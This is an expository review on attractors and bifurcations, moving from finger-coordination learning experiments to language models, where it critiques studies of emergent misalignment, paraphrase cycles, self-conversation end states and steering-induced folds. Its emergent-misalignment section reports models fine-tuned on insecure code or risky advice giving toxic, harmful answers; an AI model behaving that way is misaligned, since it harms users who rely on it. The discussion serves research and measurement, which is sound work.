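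The two routes also affect old targets differently. According to Kostrubiec and colleagues, people who acquire a pattern at 90° through a bifurcation can still produce 0° and 180° as before. People whose pattern shifts continuously from 90° to 135° stop producing 90°, at least for a while. The behavioral folds in the earlier case table caused jumps by removing the target in use. When a fold adds a target instead, something has to bring the learner into its basin. In these experiments, the lights and feedback do this.

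From their accumulated experiments, Kostrubiec and colleagues estimate that about 75% of people start with two stable patterns and 25% with three when they move at about one cycle per second. They say that no large survey exists. The first experiment fits these shares poorly, since only one of its five learners clearly started with two patterns. If the shares were right and the five were a random sample, the chance of at most one learner starting with two would be less than 2%. Those learners moved faster, at 1.75 cycles per second, but that should if anything make a middle pattern rarer. The criteria for a stable pattern also differed between experiments, so the percentages are best treated as rough.

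### Learning as slow change in a fast equation

The theory behind these experiments treats what a person learns as a change in the equation that governs their movement. Schöner, Zanone and Kelso (1992), in *Learning as Change of Coordination Dynamics*, apply this idea to practice, building on Schöner's earlier model. That model adds a remembered phase m, which also pulls on the fingers:

φ' = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ − c sin(φ − ψ) − d(m) sin(φ − m),

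m' = −(1/τ) sin(m − ψ).

The second equation describes learning. The remembered phase m moves toward the required phase ψ over a time τ. Because τ is much longer than the half second or so that the fingers take to settle, m acts as a parameter of the first equation. The strength d(m) of memory's pull grows as m approaches ψ.

Schöner simulated a learner asked to produce a phase of about 115°, with m starting at 0° and τ set to 20 seconds. He chose this τ for convenience and thought real learning was probably slower. The remembered phase rose smoothly. At first the fingers could settle near either 0° or 180°. The state near 180° disappeared after about 15 seconds, and a learner using it switched to the state closer to 0°. After about 40 seconds that state disappeared too, and the fingers jumped to a phase near the required one.

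The learning equation has exactly one attractor, m = ψ, for every required phase, so this model has no learning bifurcation. All abrupt changes come from the fast equation. Schöner also assumed for simplicity that learning doesn't depend on how well the person performs, so a jump in the fingers' behavior cannot speed up or redirect learning. Real learners got feedback after every practice trial, so this assumption may well be wrong for them.

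Kostrubiec and colleagues extended the model to cover both routes and forgetting. They wrote φ' = −V'(φ), so that attractors are the low points of the landscape

V(φ) = −a₁ cos φ − a₂ cos 2φ − a₃ cos 3φ − a₄ cos 4φ − P(φ).

The function P has a bump at the practiced phase and another at its mirror image, which makes two dips in V. Practice increases P along with one of the coefficients. For a learner with two patterns, a₁ = 1, a₂ = 3 and the other coefficients start at zero. As practice raises a₄ and P, a fold creates an attractor near 90°. For a learner with three patterns, a₄ is 3 from the start. Practice then raises a₃ instead of a₄, along with P, and the existing attractor moves from about 88° to about 131°.

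When practice stops, P fades but the coefficients keep their new values. With the values from the end of the simulated practice, the attractor created near 90° stays within 2° of 90°, while the one that moved to 131° moves back to about 102°. This agrees with Kostrubiec and colleagues' finding that, a month after practice, people who had acquired 90° could still produce it, but people who had shifted to 135° could not reproduce that pattern. They built the model to fit these findings, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. The simulation does show that one equation can produce both a permanent new attractor and a temporary shift.

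### Starting patterns or target phase

Kostrubiec and colleagues compared two groups that started with different patterns and also practiced different phases. The difference in memory could therefore come from 135° being harder to retain than 90°, whatever the learner's starting point.

Some results distinguish between the two explanations. Kostrubiec and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which people who started with two patterns practiced 135°. They first developed an attractor at 90°, which they had not been asked to produce, and it then shifted to 135°. So people with two starting patterns went through a bifurcation with either target.

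Shifts also occurred with the target that the bifurcation group had practiced. M.S. practiced 90° in 1992 and reached it by shifting the pattern at about 115°. In 1997, one learner with existing attractors near 135° and 205° practiced 270°, and the attractor near 205° moved to 270°. These cases suggest that the starting patterns explain the route, but there are only two of them. They also don't explain the difference in retention. Explaining that would require comparing people with different starting patterns a month after they had practiced the same phase.

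The samples are small throughout, and four shift learners are too few to show how often that route occurs or how much it varies. Most of the evidence, including the experiments on memory and attention and a study of transfer between limbs by Kelso and Zanone (2002), comes from one group of collaborators. Fontaine's *Reciprocal Influence of Learning a New Bimanual Coordination Pattern*, from a separate laboratory, examined how new and existing patterns of forearm movement affect each other, but its first experiment had only seven learners. The evidence for a new attractor at 90° is stronger than the evidence for two distinct routes with different effects on memory.

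### What low error and variability can show

Researchers have tested the stability of the original patterns directly by disturbing the fingers, which returned to the 0° pattern faster than to the 180° pattern. In their learning experiments, Zanone and Kelso instead inferred stability from error and variability.

Variability depends on two things. Near an attractor where small deviations shrink at rate k, random disturbances of strength Q produce a standard deviation of

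√(Q/2k).

Practice halved the standard deviation on average in the 1992 study. This could mean that deviations shrink four times as fast, or that the disturbances are only a quarter as strong, so weaker disturbances could be mistaken for a more stable pattern. The error profile helps distinguish the two, because lower noise alone wouldn't make learners produce 90° when the lights are set to 75° or 105°.

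The choice of variable matters too. Zanone and Kelso calculated relative phase from the moments when each finger was fully flexed, because the lights marked those moments. Three learners who had practiced 270° averaged 275°, 261° and 244° on this measure in sample trials, but they moved quite differently. The first moved both fingers fairly smoothly throughout the cycle. The second rested with both fingers extended, so the fingers were in phase for most of the cycle and separated only around the moments marked by the lights. The third kept the fingers in opposite positions most of the time.

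Zanone and Kelso argue that measuring phase at full flexion and measuring it continuously capture the same dynamics. But a learner can meet the new requirement by adjusting a pre-existing pattern for a fraction of each cycle. The probe then registers a new attractor in the timing of the flexions, even though the fingers spend most of the cycle in that pre-existing pattern.

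## Language models: transitions in fine-tuning and in behavior

Most studies of sudden change in language models score a model's answers to single questions at successive points in training. These studies provide evidence of fast behavioral change. Other studies keep the weights fixed and feed a model's output back to it many times, and they provide evidence of attractors in trained models. Very little work tracks how attractors change during training.

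### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialized set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models began to give toxic and harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and did not occur after training on secure code or on insecure code framed as educational.

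Two further papers from 2025 asked when the change happens. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues made the change to the weights small enough to follow. They trained a rank-one adapter, which leaves a layer's original weights W alone and adds a product of two vectors a and b:

Wx + c b(a·x).

Here x is the layer's input and c is a fixed scale. The vector a determines how strongly the adapter responds to an input, and b is the direction the adapter adds to the output.

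Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe how one can detect a turn in such a vector v during training. They compare its position at step t with its positions five steps earlier and later:

cos(v_{t−5} − v_t, v_{t+5} − v_t).

A value of −1 means that the vector moved in a straight line, 0 can mean a right-angle turn, and +1 means a complete reversal. Noise also affects this measure. In a space with many dimensions, a vector that takes independent random steps scores about 0, and one that jitters around a fixed point scores about 0.5. A spike can therefore mean that the vector turned, or only that it slowed until noise dominated its motion. To limit this problem, Rao and colleagues left out steps where the vector barely moved.

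*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarizes the main result from Turner and colleagues, whose adapters learned a direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps in several model families and sizes. The transition appeared both in the adapter's parameters and in how misalignment changed when they scaled the adapter. These observations support each other, but scaling the adapter produces a different model from the one that was trained. If the scaled model crosses a behavioral boundary, the trained model may not have crossed it.

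### Why behavior can change after the gradient peaks

Arnold and Lörch's *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* describes these transitions with order parameters. In physics, an order parameter is a quantity that distinguishes one phase from another, as magnetization distinguishes a magnet from unmagnetized iron. For a fine-tuned model, it could be the share of answers that are harmful. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* reports that Arnold and Lörch found that behavior changed well after the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) peaked, so the peak could serve as an early warning.

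The two-weight network that passes a saddle shows how a change in behavior can lag behind the peak in gradient norm. The norm peaks when the product s of the weights reaches 1/3, at t ≈ 4.3 if s starts at 0.0001. Answers that turn harmful when s exceeds 0.9 do so at t ≈ 5.7, after the peak, but answers that turn harmful at s = 0.2 do so at t ≈ 3.9, before it. The delay therefore depends on how the weights determine the answers. This network has no learning bifurcation, so a gradient peak under fixed training settings is not evidence of one.

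How much of a change in behavior we detect also depends on the order parameter. Suppose that harmful answers rise from 10% to 30% of a model's answers, polite harmless ones fall from 60% to 30%, and curt harmless ones rise from 30% to 40%. We can measure the whole change by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes, or 0.3. If we only distinguish harmful from harmless answers, the distance is 0.2, so this order parameter captures two thirds of the change.

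*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds the same problem in practice. It compares eight behaviors separately before and after fine-tuning. Models with similar overall misalignment rates could differ markedly in which behaviors had changed, and one behavior could shift a lot even when the overall rate was low. Someone relying on a single rate can also mistake a loss of capability for a change in behavior.

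### A test with repeated fine-tuning

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on financial advice in three phases of roughly 700 steps each. The data contained 6,000 questions, each with a safe and a risky answer. In one order, the model trained on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again. The other order was safe, risky, safe. The researchers used either one rank-one adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

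To measure behavior, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was above 50. If the true misalignment rate is 20%, an estimate from 400 answers has a standard error of at least two percentage points, so small fluctuations between checkpoints are weak evidence of a real change.

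The risky advice produced misalignment, as in the earlier work. When the model then trained on safe advice, the misalignment rate dropped sharply within 40 examples. With the single adapter, the rate stayed low even when training on risky advice resumed. This looks like hysteresis in the learning process, because the same data had different effects depending on what the model had learned before.

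But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the apparent instant recovery largely disappeared, and further risky training could misalign the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. Misalignment still occurred when the lengths matched, so the result mainly undermines claims about how quickly and how permanently a model recovers.

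Rao and colleagues' evidence against an internal signature of the transition is weaker. With the single adapter, the cosine measure spiked near step 200 of the first phase. They report that this spike did not correspond to a change in misalignment, but the behavior curve they compare it with, like their gradient norms, comes from the model with many adapters. The comparison therefore doesn't test Turner and colleagues' claim that the internal and behavioral changes coincide within one run.

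The later phases had many peaks and troughs, with no single spike marking recovery. This result is hard to interpret because a measure that compares positions five steps apart could easily have missed a recovery within the first five steps of safe training.

Switching from risky to safe data changes a training setting, so this design comes closer than a single run to testing for a learning bifurcation. But it covers only the two extremes, without the slow sweep between them in both directions that would help reveal a fold.

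Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned on one narrow dataset with different learning schedules to look for alternative minima of the loss. They found no strong case of a run with better broad alignment and a similar or lower training loss. This is some evidence against an easily reached second minimum, although other schedules or datasets might reveal one.

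### Sharp thresholds and late changes

Scoring answers as either misaligned or not can make a gradual change look sharp. Suppose a model's average alignment score falls steadily from 90 to 0 over 900 training steps, and individual scores vary around the average with a standard deviation of 5. If answers scoring below 30 count as misaligned, their share rises from 2% to 98% between steps 500 and 700. Rao and colleagues cite an earlier argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that this kind of measurement can make abilities appear to emerge suddenly. Plotting the average score next to the share would help, though a judge's score may not be a smooth measure either.

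*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) measures how much of the fine-tuning task models learn before emergent misalignment appears, using eight checkpoints from a 40-step run on insecure code. On average, models had completed 93% of their learning on the task by then. In five of the seven model-seed combinations that became misaligned, stopping earlier would have avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

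The mass that learned to copy a constant push behaved similarly, since its target disappeared when the loss was already close to zero. This similarity doesn't show that the two cases have the same cause. Checkpoints five steps apart are also too widely spaced to show whether misalignment appeared suddenly or grew over several steps.

None of these experiments identifies an attractor. A model writes an answer in a closed loop, because each word it produces becomes part of its input. But the answer ends after a limited number of words, whether or not the process has settled. The share of harmful answers is therefore like the average position of a mass after short episodes from eight starting points. To find the attractors, we have to let the loop run for longer.

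### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

Paraphrasing makes a simple loop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text and then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Each round used only the latest text, so the loop has the form

T_{n+1} = P(T_n),

where T is a text and P is the model's paraphrase of it.

The texts soon began to alternate between two similar versions. Wang and colleagues measured this by subtracting from 1 the average edit distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier. The score was 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, which had one of the weaker cycles. A text that never changed would also score 1, so the score alone can't show that the texts alternate. Comparing all pairs of rounds does show this, because the even-numbered versions resembled one another and so did the odd-numbered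 ones.

To test the cycle's stability, the researchers altered 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Some of that drop comes from the alterations themselves. A better test would disturb the text once and then let the loop run.

The cycle persisted when four models with different weights took turns paraphrasing, so this kind of attractor can persist despite large changes in the weights. Changing the loop had more effect. When the model also saw the previous paraphrase and had to differ from both texts, the cycle had three versions instead of two.

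The way texts were selected probably strengthened the cycles. In the main experiment, the model produced ten candidates in each round, and the most probable one became the input to the next. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycles. There must also be many different cycles, since paraphrases of unrelated sentences largely keep their different meanings. The target in this experiment is a pair of wordings for a particular text, and it doesn't indicate a preference for any subject.

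### Conversations between copies of a model

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a recurring end state in conversations between two copies of a model, which it calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarizes the finding that in more than 90% of these conversations, the models moved from philosophical exploration to mutual gratitude, and finally to symbolic messages with very few words. According to the system card, models also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of tests that gave them specific tasks or roles, including harmful ones.

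*The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that a slight bias toward these subjects grows as each copy responds to the other. A small model shows what that explanation requires. Let x be the strength of the tendency in a message, and let each reply follow

x_{n+1} = tanh(g x_n + 0.001),

where g is how strongly a reply responds to the previous message. Starting from a neutral message, the conversation settles at 0.01 if g = 0.9, at 0.14 if g = 1, and at 0.51 if g = 1.1. The first reply has x = 0.001 in all three cases, so a test of single answers to neutral questions would detect no difference.

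If training raised g quickly from 0.9 to 1.1, this would be an abrupt goal change, even though the target in use moves continuously and never loses its stability. A fold occurs near g = 1.013, but it creates another target at negative x, which a conversation that starts neutral doesn't reach. Amplification also takes time, and at g = 1.1, x is only 0.16 after 30 replies, well short of its final value.

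Real conversations are harder to describe as a dynamical system. The model reads the whole transcript, so the state gets longer with every message and can't return exactly to an earlier value. Researchers instead look for recurring features of the latest messages.

Ko and Geiping turned each message into a vector of 384 numbers that represents its content and style. They studied 20-turn debates on 20 topics between different models, using debates between two copies of the same model as a baseline. Conversations between copies began in a shared region of this space and moved toward regions characteristic of each model. This happened even without assigned debate positions, and runs with three random seeds ended in similar places.

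One of the scores they use to show that these regions are separate is less informative than it seems. For model A, it divides the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model B by the spread W_A of A's own endpoints. This equals

1 + (W_B + D²)/W_A,

where W_B is the spread of B's endpoints and D is the distance between the two centers. Ko and Geiping interpret values above 1 as separation, but the score can't be below 1. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2. The reported scores range from 1.50 to 4.08, and four of the eight are below 2. The paths of the conversations and the repeated runs are better evidence for model-specific end regions.

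When different models debated, each usually moved toward the region where its partner tended to end up. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way on average, and GPT-4.1 nano about 67%. They also drifted in other directions, so the result wasn't just a mixture of the two styles. The partner is part of each model's environment, so tests for changes in a model have to keep the partner fixed.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that spiritual or symbolic endings also occur in models other than Claude Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached this state within the first half of a dialogue and stayed in it. This is evidence that the state persists, but to establish that it is an attractor, someone would have to interrupt the conversation with an unrelated message and see whether the models return to it.

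The usual topic also differs between generations of Claude. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results for 200 conversations per model, lists consciousness as the most common topic for Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and performativity for Opus 4.6 (about 46%). These models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether the change was gradual or which part of training caused it.

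Asking a model about its state can also influence the result. *Mapping LLM attractor states* (2026), by Bricknell, identifies clusters of responses in DeepSeek V3. A reader objected that the clusters might come from the question used to probe the model, and suggested repeating the test with a very different question. The lights used to probe finger movements raise a similar problem, but the researchers in the finger-movement studies varied the requested phase and could see which responses shifted with it.

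### A fold in a language model's feedback loop

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, simplified the loop enough to compute its attractors. Normally a language model chooses one token, a word or part of a word, and adds it to the text. Jones instead fed back the average of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

x_{n+1} = Σⱼ pⱼ(x_n) eⱼ.

Here eⱼ is the vector that represents token j, and pⱼ is the probability the model gives it. The prompt stays the same and each new average replaces the last, so the state never grows. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the model Jones studied most closely, the state contains 896 numbers.

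Jones kept the weights fixed and varied the temperature and the strength α of a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the activity of a middle layer. Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens. The main steering vector was the average difference in activity between eight philosophical sentences and eight neutral ones. At an α of 0.07, the added vector is 7% of the typical size of the layer's activity.

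At some settings, the loop has more than one attractor. With α = 0.0642 and a temperature of about 0.70, it can repeat "is it" forever or repeat a blank line followed by "The existence", depending on its starting state. The quoted text shows the most probable tokens, since the state is always an average. Jones searched a grid of 49,152 combinations of α and temperature from several starting states and found attractors of both families at 9,675 of them. At one combination, a computer-assisted proof confirmed that a stable cycle of two states and a stable cycle of three coexist.

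The "is it" cycle disappears in a fold. At a temperature of about 0.77, it meets an unstable cycle at α ≈ 0.0628 and both vanish. Near the fold, the change over one two-step cycle is approximately

u → u + aε + bu²,

where u measures the distance along the critical direction and ε is how far α has passed the fold. Jones computed a and b from the network's derivatives and found that their product is about 123.

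Past the fold, the loop slows down where the cycle used to be. It should take about π/√(abε) cycles to pass, which is about 28 cycles for ε = 0.0001 and 283 for ε = 0.000001. The loop can write "is it" many times after the attractor has disappeared. In tests at four other folds, predictions of this kind were within one cycle of the measured time in 42 of 48 cases, so the fold explains the timing as well as the change in the text.

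The loop can also be chaotic. Jones ran the same loops twice, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters rounding errors. The most probable tokens eventually differed between the two runs in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 periodic ones. Chaotic motion amplifies small errors, which tend to shrink near a stable cycle.

A layer with an added bias equal to the steering vector would produce the same loop. Steering strength can therefore be treated as one of the model's parameters, and these folds are behavioral bifurcations along one direction in parameter space. But Jones chose the steering strength by hand, and training might never move the parameters in that direction. Ordinary text generation also differs from this loop because it feeds back individual tokens and its context grows.

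### Following conversations across training checkpoints

The informal study *models have some pretty funny attractor states* tracks the end states of conversations through training. Its author had copies of OLMo, a family of models with public training checkpoints, talk to each other for 30 turns, starting from five open-ended prompts. The checkpoints came from supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

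Early in supervised fine-tuning, the models repeated stock assistant phrases and added ever longer chains of postscripts. At step 6,000 of this stage, all five conversations locked into exact repetition. Preference training led to more varied conversations, including programming tutorials and fantasy stories, with no clear common ending. Early in reinforcement learning, the models discussed physics and biology. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had shrunk to short, meditative phrases.

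These results show that conversation endings can change a great deal during post-training, but not that a bifurcation occurred. The conversations at each checkpoint started from the same five prompts, so an old ending could still be stable at a later checkpoint even if those prompts no longer led to it. One could check by giving a later checkpoint the end of an earlier checkpoint's conversation and seeing whether it continues in the same way. The checkpoints are also too far apart to show how abruptly the endings changed, and five conversations are too few to estimate how common each ending was.

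In the comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a reader measured how many times smaller each file of conversations became when compressed, which is a rough measure of repetition. Four files labeled with the same checkpoint, step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model, had ratios between 17 and 54. The files from steps 3,000 to 10,790 all fell within that range. The reinforcement-learning checkpoints had lower ratios, about 15 to 17, so the difference between the two stages is clearer than any trend within supervised fine-tuning.

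The author suspects that long conversations weaken the effects of post-training and return a model to the habits it learned in pretraining. The repeated tokens at early checkpoints fit that idea. The reinforcement-learning results fit it less well, because the conversations became more uniform again after much more post-training.
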